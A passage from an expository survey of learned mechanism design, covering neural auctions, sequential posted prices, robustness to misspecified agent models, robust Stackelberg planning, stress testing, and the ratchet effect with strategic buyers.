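The 0.908 in the first row probably comes from RegretFormer, since RegretNet's published figure for this setting is 0.878, the same as GemNet's. You et al. found that RegretFormer's regret here was about 0.02, compared with 0.0006 in its original test. Exact truthfulness may therefore reduce revenue very little, rather than by the roughly 3% that the first row suggests. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* supports this with upper limits on revenue that are only 1.8% above GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and 3.7% above it for three bidders and two items.

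GemNet is less general and requires more computation. It handles only bidders whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the separate items, or who want just one item. The grid grows quickly with the number of bidders and items, although shortcuts reduced the average number of yes-or-no variables in each integer program from 548,866 to 28 in the smallest setting.

Researchers are extending both approaches. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) presents a method for learning auctions for bidders who value particular combinations of items, but these auctions are only approximately truthful. According to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), other recent work has extended exactly truthful menus to large numbers of combinations. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) changes the payments of affine maximisers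 to use correlations between bidders' values. Training with a penalty can give an auction low average regret, but in 2024 Wang and colleagues knew of no general method for then making it dominant-strategy truthful.

### Prices offered to one agent at a time

Brero, Eden and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, train a simpler kind of menu. The principal visits the agents one by one and posts a price for each remaining item, and each agent buys whatever it likes best at those prices. Since an agent meets the principal only once, its choice can affect the prices that others see but not its own. It does not need to think about the other agents or its own later decisions.

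The principal learns which agent to visit next and what prices to post. It observes the purchases and receives a reward at the end, such as social welfare. Training needs no inner loop for agents to learn, because their best response to any set of prices is easy to compute. If training goes badly, the prices will be poor, but the agents still have no reason to buy anything other than what they want.

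Suppose there is one item, and two agents each value it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. The principal offers it to one agent for 2, and if that agent refuses, gives it to the other for nothing. The item goes to an agent who values it at 3 whenever there is one, so average welfare is 2.5, the highest possible. If the price were 0 for both, average welfare would be 2, because the first agent would take the item even when valuing it at 1. If the price were 2 for both, average welfare would be 2.25, because the item would go unsold when both agents value it at 1.

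Brero and colleagues prove that the best prices must sometimes depend on what earlier agents bought, even when all agents have the same distribution of values. For example, if the first of three agents buys one of two identical items, the price of the other item should rise. When values are correlated, it can also help to start with a "bellwether", an agent whose decision gives information about what the others would pay.

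This simplicity may reduce welfare somewhat. If two agents' values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best plan offers the item to one agent for 0.5 and gives it to the other if the first declines. Average welfare is then 0.625, compared with 0.667 in a second-price auction, which always gives the item to the agent who values it more. Computing the best prices is also NP-hard in some settings with several items, so reinforcement learning may not find them.

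### Games played over time

*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) extends the penalty on regret to games with many moves. In its mechanism, ReMBo, the players report their traits, each receives a recommended complete policy, and they then play without further guidance or payments. A player can lie about their traits, ignore the recommendation, or both.

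For example, suppose a driver truthfully tells a navigation app that she is going home. She has to share a bridge with other traffic, and the trip takes 20 minutes. No other route would be faster. If she claims to be heading north, the app keeps other traffic off the bridge and tells her to continue north after crossing. Following those directions would take her to the wrong place, but if she lies and turns off after the bridge, she gets home in 12 minutes.

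ReMBo therefore defines regret as the most a player could gain by choosing any report and any policy together. A second penalty covers staying out, where a player keeps its trait private and plays its best response to the others. Separate networks learn the profitable deviations by reinforcement learning, while the mechanism learns to raise welfare and reduce the gains from these deviations. In five simulated games, including lane changing and road congestion, welfare was competitive with that of learners trained to cooperate, and players had much less incentive to deviate.

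If the average gain from the best deviation is at most ε, then taking part, reporting honestly and obeying form an approximate Bayesian equilibrium. As with RegretNet, the weak point of this guarantee is that the networks may miss the best deviation. They have more to search than in RegretNet because each candidate is a whole policy rather than a false bid. The method also assumes the designer has a simulator of the game and knows the probability of each trait.

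### When the population changes

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility does not depend on the distribution of traits, so truthful reporting remains in each agent's interest when the population changes. Bayesian incentive compatibility can fail when the assumed distribution is wrong, as it did in Myerson's bargaining plan.

Consider an auction with two bidders in which the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. This is what the mediator in the revelation principle does for a first-price auction with uniform values. A bidder with value v who reports x against a truthful rival wins with probability x and gains v − x/2, for an expected payoff of

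x × (v − x/2) = vx − x²/2.

The payoff peaks where v − x = 0, so the best report is the truth.

Now suppose that high values become more common, and the probability that the rival's value is below w is w² instead of w. The expected payoff becomes

x² × (v − x/2) = vx² − x³/2.

Under the same rules but with the changed population, the slope of a bidder's average payoff is 2vx − 1.5x², where v is the bidder's value and x is the report. The slope is zero at x = 4v/3, which is the best report for values up to 0.75. Bidders with higher values do best by reporting 1. A bidder with a value of 0.6, for example, earns 0.128 on average by reporting 0.8, compared with 0.108 by reporting truthfully.

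RegretNet aims for dominant-strategy truthfulness, but its average regret depends on the population as well as the network. If 1% of cases have a regret of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01. If the share of such cases grows to 10%, the average rises to 0.1 even though the network hasn't changed. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* proves that, with enough training samples, average regret on new samples will be close to that on the training samples, but only if both come from the same distribution. Even an average of exactly zero guarantees truthfulness only if the distribution covers every possible combination of values.

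GemNet's guarantee holds for any distribution within the range of values it was built for, and agents facing posted prices have no reason to misreport, whatever their values. But a truthful mechanism can still perform badly in a new population. If a single buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the best posted price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. If the buyer's value falls by half, the buyer will almost never pay 0.5 and average revenue drops to zero, although the buyer still has no reason to lie. A price of 0.25 would have earned 0.125 on average.

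### Collusion and other preferences

Regret measures what one agent can gain while the others' reports stay fixed, so zero regret does not rule out collusion. In the second-price auction with bids of 10, 15 and 12, the winner pays 12. If the bidder who offered 12 agrees to stay out, the winner pays only 10 and can share the 2 saved with that bidder. Neither could have gained this by lying alone. Guresti and colleagues likewise consider only deviations by a single player.

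The guarantees also assume that bidders value each item separately. Suppose a bidder values two items at 1 together but at nothing separately, and the auction accepts only one number per item. If the bidder reports zero for each, it gives up the pair. If it reports 0.5 for each, it might win only one item and pay, say, 0.4 for it. The bidder has no way to report what it wants, so a calculation of regret that assumes separate values does not apply.

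A bidder may also care about what others pay. A firm that values a licence at 12 and expects a competitor to bid 15 may bid 14 to make the competitor pay more. Under the usual assumptions, the firm gains nothing from this lie, but the lie may be profitable if the extra cost weakens the competitor.

Even agents with the assumed preferences may fail to see that honesty is best, as many people did in the experiment with deferred acceptance.

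## When the real agents differ from the model

A proof that honesty is in an agent's interest covers only the choice of whether to be honest, and it holds only if the agent wants what the builder assumed. Everything else a learned mechanism achieves depends on the agent model, which is never exactly right. Misspecification is any difference between the agent model and the agents who actually use the mechanism. A small difference can eliminate the mechanism's whole benefit, even though a larger one may do little harm.

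### Kinds of misspecification and their symptoms

Agents may differ from the model in what they want, how well they pursue it, how far ahead they look, which equilibrium they reach, and whether they act together. Each difference tends to produce a distinct pattern in the records.

| Difference | Example | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Effort costs workers more than the builder assumed | Agents respond consistently, but not at the predicted threshold |
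| Rationality | Applicants submit false rankings although honesty is best | Scattered mistakes, most common when the options pay nearly the same |
| Patience | A firm accepts a loss this year to protect its reputation | Agents give up money early on and stop doing so near the end |
| Choice of equilibrium | One town buys telephones while another, at the same price, does not | Groups under identical rules settle on different outcomes |
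| Coordination | Sellers all keep their prices high | Agents pass up gains that each could make alone |

The real agents can also have a different mix of traits from the agents in training, and this difference alone may make lying profitable in an auction.

Different departures from the model can produce the same outcome. High prices, for example, may mean that sellers have higher costs than the model assumed or that they are colluding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which simple learning programs set prices in a repeated market. The programs learned separately and never communicated, yet they kept prices above the competitive level and punished any program that undercut the others. A regulator could distinguish the two explanations by making one seller cut its price for a single round. Colluding rivals would cut their prices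 in retaliation and later return to the high price, while rivals with high costs could not cut theirs by much.

### Why accurate forecasts can mislead a policy maker

The Lucas critique began as an argument about economic forecasting. Around 1970, economists compared government policies by simulating them in statistical models fitted to past data. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons were worthless, even though the models forecast well. The models' equations summarised people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and the equations change with them.

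In one of Lucas's examples, sellers produce more than usual when prices turn out higher than they expected, because they mistake some of the general rise for extra demand for their own goods. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. While inflation averages 2%, sellers expect 2%, so output is 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. A statistician could fit an equation that matched every one of these years, and would conclude that each point of inflation raises output by half a per cent. If the government acted on this and raised average inflation to 4%, output would rise only until sellers came to expect 4%, and would then return to normal.

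Lucas thought that an economist has some chance of forecasting how people will respond to a rule they know and understand, but not how they will respond to a series of unexplained changes. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take the citizens "into their confidence". This is an argument for mechanisms that a principal can publish and explain, such as the short formula that replaced the learned network in Koster and colleagues' common-pool game.

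### Rules that need less knowledge

The economist Robert Wilson made a related criticism of mechanism design in 1985. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a call to weaken the assumption that everyone knows facts that are really private, such as how likely other people are to have particular traits. The second-price auction does not rely on this assumption.

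Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), turned the criticism into a theory. They ask what a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium whatever agents believe about each other's traits. One safe method is to make honesty best for each agent whatever the others' traits are, provided the others are honest too. Economists call this ex post incentive compatibility. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own trait, this is equivalent to dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Bergemann and Morris prove that, in a broad class of problems, a rule that works for all beliefs must be ex post incentive compatible. This class includes problems where the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of traits. When the budget has to balance, the condition can be stricter than robustness requires.

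Making a mechanism robust can mean fewer trades. In Myerson's bargaining plan, trade goes through with probability 5/6 when only one side is eager, and lying becomes profitable once more than half of the traders on the other side are eager. Lowering the probability makes lying less attractive. At 5/8, a $0 seller who faces an eager buyer gets $50 by being honest and an average of $50 by lying (5/8 × $80). Lying to a reluctant buyer only loses the sale, so honesty is best whatever the share of eager buyers.

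| Share of eager traders up to which honesty is best | Probability of trade when one side is eager | Average gain from trade at fifty-fifty odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5/6 | $33.33 |
| 60% | 3/4 | $32.50 |
| 100% | 5/8 | $31.25 |

Complete protection against wrong odds reduces the gains here by about 6%, and partial protection reduces them by less. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) similarly treats robustness as a matter of degree, so a designer can work out how the set of workable mechanisms changes as the possible error grows.

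The main objection to robust design is that it can lose much more than 6% of revenue. Suppose a seller knows only that a buyer's value lies between 0.1 and 1. A price of 0.1 guarantees the most revenue, since any higher price might earn nothing. But if values are uniform over that range, a price of 0.5 earns 0.28 on average, so a seller who charges 0.1 gives up almost two thirds of the possible revenue.

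A less pessimistic seller could minimise the largest possible shortfall from what she would have earned had she known the buyer's value. At a price of 0.1, the shortfall can reach 0.9. At 0.5, it never exceeds 0.5, whether the buyer's value is just below the price or as high as 1. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) considers both objectives for a principal who doesn't know the distribution of one agent's traits. In that problem, one mechanism with a linear payment rule is optimal for both. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, regards worst-case models as a complement to models with assumed probabilities, which seems right when the builder only partly trusts the available data.

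### A bonus that fails when the model is slightly wrong

Suppose an agent chooses an effort, a, that benefits other people by a and costs the agent a²/(2k), where a higher k means that effort is easier. Welfare is a − a²/(2k), which peaks at a = k. In the agent model, k = 1, so the ideal effort is 1, which costs the agent 0.5. The smallest bonus that induces this effort is 0.5, paid only if effort reaches 1. The agent breaks even and, by the usual convention, accepts, so welfare is 0.5.

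If k is really 0.9, an effort of 1 costs the agent 0.556. The bonus no longer covers this cost, so the agent does nothing and welfare falls to 0. The table compares this bonus with three alternatives.

| Rule | Welfare if k = 1 | Welfare if k = 0.9 | Welfare if k = 0.8 | Payment if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for an effort of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.56 for an effort of 1 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.56 |
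| 0.5 for an effort of √0.9 (just under 0.949) | 0.499 | 0.449 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 per unit of effort | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1 |

The subsidy of 1 per unit gives the agent the full benefit of each unit of effort, so the agent chooses a = k and the principal doesn't need to know k. The subsidy costs her twice as much as the original bonus. The lower target achieves nearly the same welfare for half the money, but it fails if k is 0.8. If raising each coin in taxes destroys 0.1 coins of value elsewhere, welfare after that loss is 0.449 with the lower target and 0.4 with the subsidy when k is 1, and 0.399 and 0.36 when k is 0.9. The subsidy is worth its price only if the model might be off by more than about 10%.

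Linear payments like the subsidy also protect a principal who doesn't know everything an agent can do. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, the best contract pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the agent 0.5 on average. Suppose he also knows a trick that takes no effort and yields 7 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The trick earns him 0.6 on average, so he uses it, and the principal keeps 0.8 instead of 3.5. If she gives him 51% of every result instead, the trick earns him 0.71 and high effort earns him 1.06, so he works hard and she keeps 2.94. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) proves under quite general conditions that a linear contract is optimal for a principal who judges contracts by their worst case over the actions she doesn't know about.

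Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, show that a slight error about buyers' preferences can cause a seller with a menu of products a large loss, because a buyer may switch to a very different item. They also propose a fix. Suppose a deluxe version sells for 100 at a profit of 60, and a basic version sells for 50 at a profit of 20. In the seller's model, a buyer values them at 110 and 60, so he gains 10 from either and is willing to take the deluxe version. If he actually values it at 109, he takes the basic version and the seller loses 40 of profit. Madarász and Prat propose that she cut each price by a fixed share of the item's profit. With a share of 10%, the prices become 94 and 48, the buyer prefers the deluxe version by 3, and she earns 54. The most profitable items get the largest discounts, so buyers who are close to indifferent move towards them. The loss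 from misspecification then shrinks smoothly to zero as the model approaches the truth.

### Why optimisation favours brittle rules

An optimiser will tend to find the fragile bonus because paying more than the agent needs costs the principal money. If the modelled agent strictly prefers to accept, the principal can lower the bonus a little and still get the same effort in simulation. The search continues until the modelled agent is indifferent, and then even a tiny error in the model can mean that a real agent chooses differently.

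Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove a version of this for leaders who commit to random choices, such as a schedule of surprise audits. Suppose an audit costs a tax office 1 and cheating costs it 10, detected or not. A taxpayer gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 3 if he is caught. He is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of an audit is 25%, so that is the office's best choice if he complies in that case. The office then loses 0.25 on average, but it would lose 10.25 if he cheated, which is just as good for him.

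Bulinski and colleagues show that such cases are the norm. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are random, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, and either it involves no randomisation or the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader worse off. A small adjustment removes the tie and, in most games, lowers the leader's payoff by almost nothing. With a 26% chance of an audit, the taxpayer does better by being honest, but only by 0.04, so a slight misjudgement could still lower the office's payoff by more than 10.

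Searching through many rules adds another bias, even without ties. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally good, and the simulation scores each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1 coin. The rule with the highest score will look about 3.2 coins better than it is. A more powerful search examines more rules, so the overestimate is larger.

### Planning for responses that are nearly best

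Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build a margin for error into the design problem. The follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best available, and the leader plans for whichever of these is worst for her. The same margin applies whether the follower miscalculates or the leader misjudges what he wants.

In the bonus example, an agent with k = 1 gains 0.05 by meeting the target of √0.9. That target therefore protects the principal against an agent who would pass up a gain smaller than 0.05, as well as against one whose k is 0.9. Gan and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the leader loses at most an amount proportional to δ by planning this way when δ is small. Finding even a close approximation of the best robust commitment is NP-hard, although the ordinary version is easy to solve.

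With several followers, the leader also has to consider which equilibrium they will reach. A single follower who is indifferent loses nothing by doing what the leader prefers. But *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that the equilibrium that is best for the leader may leave every follower worse off than another equilibrium would. The leader therefore should not count on it, and a cautious one plans for the equilibrium that is worst for her.

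### Training against the worst approximate equilibrium

*Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of caution in a method for training a principal. It illustrates the aim with a small game in which the principal chooses between two rules, T and B, and the agent chooses L or R.

| | Agent chooses L | Agent chooses R |
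|---|---|---|
| T | Principal 100, agent 100 | Principal 50, agent 99 |
| B | Principal 99, agent 100 | Principal 99, agent 99 |

The agent always does better with L than with R, so ordinary training picks T for the principal, with an expected payoff of 100. But R gives the agent only 1 less than L. If the agent makes that small mistake, the principal gets 50 under T and still gets 99 under B. Her robust choice is B, which lowers her expected payoff by 1 and removes a risk of losing 50.

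The general objective is

choose x₀ to maximise [min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x)],

where x₀ is the principal's policy, u₀ is her payoff, and X(x₀) is the set of ways in which the agents might plausibly respond. Zhao and colleagues use approximate coarse correlated equilibria for this set. These are patterns of joint play, possibly coordinated by a shared signal such as a traffic light, in which no agent could gain more than ε on average by always taking one fixed action instead. The set includes all the usual equilibria as well as some coordinated behaviour.

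Finding the worst member of this set is NP-hard in general. In some games, even finding an equilibrium that is any worse for the principal than her favourite one is NP-hard. A simulation that settles in a harmless equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that no harmful one exists.

The problem becomes manageable in smooth games, where selfish behaviour can do only limited damage. Let cᵢ be agent i's cost and C the total cost. A game is smooth with constants λ and μ if, for any two patterns of play x and x*,

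Σ cᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(x*) + μC(x).

The left side adds up the cost to each agent if it alone switched from x to its part in x*. If x is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so this sum is at least C(x). Rearranging gives C(x) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] × C(x*). When drivers choose routes and the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, λ/(1 − μ) is 2.5, so total travel time in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. This ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses through selfish behaviour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that smoothness extends the limit to coarse correlated equilibria.

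Zhao and colleagues prove that simple learning procedures can then quickly find an approximate equilibrium that is bad for the principal, though not always the worst one. In the traffic example, the equilibrium does at least 40% of the greatest possible damage, up to a small error. The proof also requires smoothness in a modified game where agents care only about hurting the principal.

The parameter ε represents bounded rationality. Zhao and colleagues show that a large enough ε covers agents whose payoffs differ somewhat from the model, agents who don't quite maximise their payoffs, and agents who look further ahead than the modelled agents do. This result is barely informative for patient agents. If an agent values each later round at 0.9 of the one before, the formula sets ε at ten times the largest payoff, so every possible behaviour counts as an approximate equilibrium.

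### The robust tax planner

The algorithm with the proof is too slow for a simulated economy, so Zhao and colleagues replaced its core with ordinary reinforcement learning. The practical version repeats four steps:

1. Copies of the agents train for a while on their own payoffs under the current mechanism. The amount by which their earnings improve is an estimate of what the original agents are giving up.
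2. The software adjusts a weight, λᵢ, for each agent to keep this sacrifice near the permitted level.
3. The original agents train on the reward (λᵢuᵢ − u₀)/(1 + λᵢ), which mixes their own payoff with harm to the principal.
4. The principal trains slowly against these agents.

A small weight makes an agent hostile, and a large one makes it self-interested. In a test game, fixed weights missed some of the approximate equilibria that adjustable weights found.

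Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the AI Economist's simulated economy. All the planners in the table below were trained on agents with a risk aversion of 0.23, then tested on agents that had other levels of risk aversion or acted more randomly. The scores are equality times productivity.

| Tax policy | Original agents | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | Noisy agents | Very noisy agents |
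|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The paper's main claim is that welfare improves by 15% even with unseen, boundedly rational taxpayers. That figure matches the robust planner's welfare gain over no taxes with the original agents (375 versus 326). With the unseen agents, the gain ranged from 1% to 23%.

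The comparison with the ordinary AI Economist is more informative. The robust planner scored about 3% lower than the ordinary planner with the original agents and 33% higher with the most risk-averse ones. With those risk-averse agents, the ordinary planner did worse than no taxes. In the other four tests, the two planners were within 3% of each other. So the robust method prevented one serious failure in exchange for a small loss with the original agents. The Saez formula scored even higher with the most risk-averse agents, at 189 compared with the robust planner's 164, although it involves no training for robustness.

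The way runs were selected weakens the evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained nine planners for each learning method and dropped the worst six evaluation runs. For the robust method, they first picked the nine from up to 15 candidates by their scores with agents whose risk aversion was 0.27. They also used these agents to set the permitted sacrifice. Those agents were therefore not truly unseen. A government that trained a single planner could not count on getting one of the good runs.

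### Safety margins that shrink as data arrive

A principal can also start with a generous margin and reduce it as it learns about the agents. Han and colleagues develop such a method for paying data labelers when nobody can check every answer. In their example, two workers each decide whether a picture shows a cat or a tiger. A worker who looks carefully spends effort worth 0.1 and gets the right answer 90% of the time. Each worker receives R if their labels agree and pays R if they differ.

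Two careful, honest workers who are each 90% accurate agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each expects 0.82R − 0.18R = 0.64R. A worker who guesses expects nothing. The smallest R that covers the 0.1 cost of looking is therefore 0.1/0.64 = 5/32, or about 0.16. If the workers are really only 80% accurate, they agree 68% of the time and expect 0.36R. At R = 5/32 that is 0.056, which is less than the cost of looking, so they stop looking. An R of 1 would keep them working at any accuracy above about 66%, but if they are 90% accurate, the principal would pay each of them 0.64 per picture instead of 0.1. An R of 0.28 is enough for 80% accuracy, and she would pay each worker 0.18 per picture if they are 90% accurate.

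Han and colleagues' method, called DRAM, first buys correct labels from an outside source and pays workers well for matching them. It uses the workers' reports to estimate how often they agree, then chooses payments that keep honesty worthwhile for every set of probabilities close to the estimate. As reports accumulate, the estimate improves and this range narrows. The workers stay honest with high probability throughout, and the total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds lead to about ten times the overpayment. No adaptive method can do substantially better in the worst case. These guarantees assume that workers' accuracy is constant and that workers care only about their pay in the current round.

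Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for the worst probability distribution near the one the data suggest. Snow and Krishnamurthy add a version of it to their revealed-preference method for cases where the designer has only a limited sample of each agent's choices. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The addition protects against sampling error in the observed behaviour, but not against a switch to an equilibrium the designer has never seen.

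### Stress tests

Robust training covers only the errors that its builder thought of, so a finished mechanism still needs tests that could reveal others. The methods above suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the mechanism and record what the agent model predicts, including how much outcomes should vary between agents and groups.
2. Run the mechanism on types of agent that played no part in training or tuning. Change payoffs, randomness and patience one at a time, then together, and score simple rules on the same agents.
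3. Train new agents under the mechanism with different learning algorithms and starting points. If they settle on different outcomes, the mechanism probably has several equilibria.
4. Train agents to exploit the mechanism. Some should maximise their own payoffs, some should harm the principal at little cost to themselves, and some should share a reward, which would reveal profitable collusion.
5. Run a small trial with real participants and compare the results with the recorded predictions.

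If a small change in the agents causes a sudden drop in the score, the mechanism probably relies on a threshold like the one in the bonus example, and adding a margin may be an easy fix. The trial is still necessary because simulated agents can all share the same mistake, as Koster and colleagues' rational players did.

The clearest demonstration of the last step comes from experiments with fish. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) used a plastic guppy that a robot under the tank moves with magnets. For each of four models of how a guppy responds to a companion, they trained a policy to steer the robot and lead the simulated fish to a series of goals. They then ran every policy with live guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. As in mechanism design, a policy trained on a model has to influence real agents that may respond differently,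 although guppies do not report traits or receive payments.

| Model of the fish | Goals reached in simulation | Goals reached with live fish |
|---|---|---|
| Always swims towards the robot | 1,087 | 177 |
| Reacts according to distance zones | 733 | 104 |
| Moves under simulated social forces | 917 | 378 |
| Neural network trained on recordings | 212 | 232 |

The first three models predicted two to seven times too many goals. The policy trained on the first model had learned to go to each goal and wait there regardless of what the fish did, which is ideal if fish always follow.

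The policy trained on the social-force model led live fish to 378 goals, compared with 232 for the policy trained on the neural network, even though the neural network predicted the outcome best. A builder choosing a mechanism should therefore compare the observed results directly, and use the gap between prediction and observation to decide which model to trust for the next design.

Tests in simulation would have given some warning. When Hocke and colleagues ran each policy on the other three simulated fish, its results changed sharply. Repeating the training with new random starting points revealed much less, because policies trained on the same model performed alike. The variance between models was 134 times the variance within them.

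Even the neural network's good match was partly a result of averaging. Its predicted and observed totals differed by only about one goal per trial, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 7.8 goals. The simulated trials all went much the same way, whereas some live guppies followed the robot closely and others kept their distance. The live guppies' interest also declined slightly over the 15 minutes, which none of the models predicted.

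## When agents change their behaviour because the principal learns from it

Han and colleagues' guarantee for their payments to data labelers holds only if the workers ignore how today's reports affect later pay. Agents who look further ahead may accept a loss now to get a rule that is better for them later.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 and a seller asks 0.8. If they meet only once, the buyer gains 0.2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Now suppose they meet twice, and the seller keeps the price at 0.8 after a purchase but cuts it to 0.4 after a refusal. If the buyer gives the second round weight d, accepting both times gains 0.2 + 0.2d, while refusing once and then paying 0.4 gains 0.6d. Refusing the first offer is therefore better if d exceeds 0.5.

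The price cut makes sense if some buyers actually value the good less. The table shows the seller's average revenue per buyer over both rounds when half the buyers value the good at 1 and half at 0.5.

| Prices | Buyers consider only the current round | Buyers have a d above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.8 after a purchase or 0.4 after a refusal | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 in both rounds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
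| 0.4 in both rounds | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Compared with a fixed price, learning raises revenue by a quarter if buyers are short-sighted and halves it if they are not.

### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem, known as the ratchet effect, in central planning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of planning. A factory that does well this year faces a harder target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back.

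*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses a planner who cannot commit to how she will revise her incentive scheme. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to her, and making y units costs an ordinary firm y²/2 and an efficient firm y²/4. She pays a bonus of 1 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 0.5. An ordinary firm makes one unit and breaks even. An efficient firm earns a profit of 0.5 if it makes two units and 0.25 if it makes one.

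Hiding its efficiency therefore costs the firm 0.25 this year. But if the firm makes two units, the planner learns that it is efficient and raises next year's fee to 1, which leaves the firm with nothing. If the planner believes the firm is ordinary, the firm can keep 0.5 next year, so hiding pays if d is above 0.5.

If d is 1, the planner has to raise the first year's bonus to 1.41 to make the efficient firm reveal itself, although a unit is worth only 1 to her. If the efficient firm were only 10% more productive than the ordinary one, the bonus would have to be about 3.3, and she would gain much less from telling them apart. Freixas and colleagues show that she may do better by offering terms that only an efficient firm would accept, even though an ordinary firm would then shut down.

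The problem is worse when firms' efficiencies vary continuously. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proves that if the regulator cannot commit, no first-period scheme makes every type of firm reveal itself. Suppose a firm imitates one whose costs are higher by a small amount, x. It loses an amount proportional to x² this period, because its profit is nearly flat around its best choice. Next period it gains an amount proportional to x, because the regulator overestimates its costs. When x is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss.

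The problem remains even when both sides are patient. Gerardi and Maestri study a firm that can offer only short-term contracts to a worker of unknown productivity in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*. When both are extremely patient, the firm never learns anything about the worker's productivity if productive workers are rare, and it fires unproductive workers at the start if productive workers are common.

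*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Field evidence is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier studies can find a ratchet effect where none exists.

A learned principal that infers agents' traits during use creates the same incentive. M³RL's manager infers workers' preferences from their movements, so a worker who would collect stone for a bonus of 1 could walk towards the wood first and get 2. Shu and Tian's workers could not try this because they followed rules.

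### Prices that learn from one buyer

Many auctions for advertising space attract a single bidder, so the seller's revenue depends entirely on the minimum price it sets. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller who announces a pricing algorithm and a single buyer who then chooses the best strategy against it. They define strategic regret as how much less the seller earns than it would by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price, which differs from an agent's gain from misreporting.

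Standard learning algorithms can do very badly here. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles near 0.01. By the usual measure it has done well, because no other fixed price would have earned more from the same responses.

Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone for a buyer whose value never changes. The price starts at 1, falls after each refusal, and never rises. For 10,000 rounds, their recommended setting cuts the price by about 1% per refusal. A buyer who values the good at 0.5 and gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before refuses until the price is about 0.46, and the seller earns roughly 4,520 of a possible 5,000. If the weight is 0.999, she refuses until the price is about 0.046, and the seller earns about 440.

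When the buyer's value varies, their Phased algorithm alternates between trying out prices and charging the one that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie during the charging rounds, since those rounds do not affect later prices. Lying during the trial rounds means passing up good purchases, and the algorithm runs enough of these rounds that an impatient buyer loses more by lying than they gain.

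No algorithm can make the average shortfall per round approach zero against a buyer who does not discount future rounds. A buyer with a value of 1 can always copy the behaviour of a buyer with a value of 0.5 and get the same goods at the same prices. The proof can therefore treat the averages over all rounds as a one-time mechanism in which honesty is optimal, much as in the revelation principle. Every such mechanism collects less than some buyers would pay, however many rounds there are. A price of 0.5, for example, collects only half of what a buyer with a value of 1 would pay, and nothing from a buyer with a value of 0.49.

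The seller can still learn the buyer's value by posting random prices, because the buyer answers honestly when her answers don't affect later prices. But the seller cannot profit from what it learns, since the buyer would have answered differently if she had expected the seller to use it.

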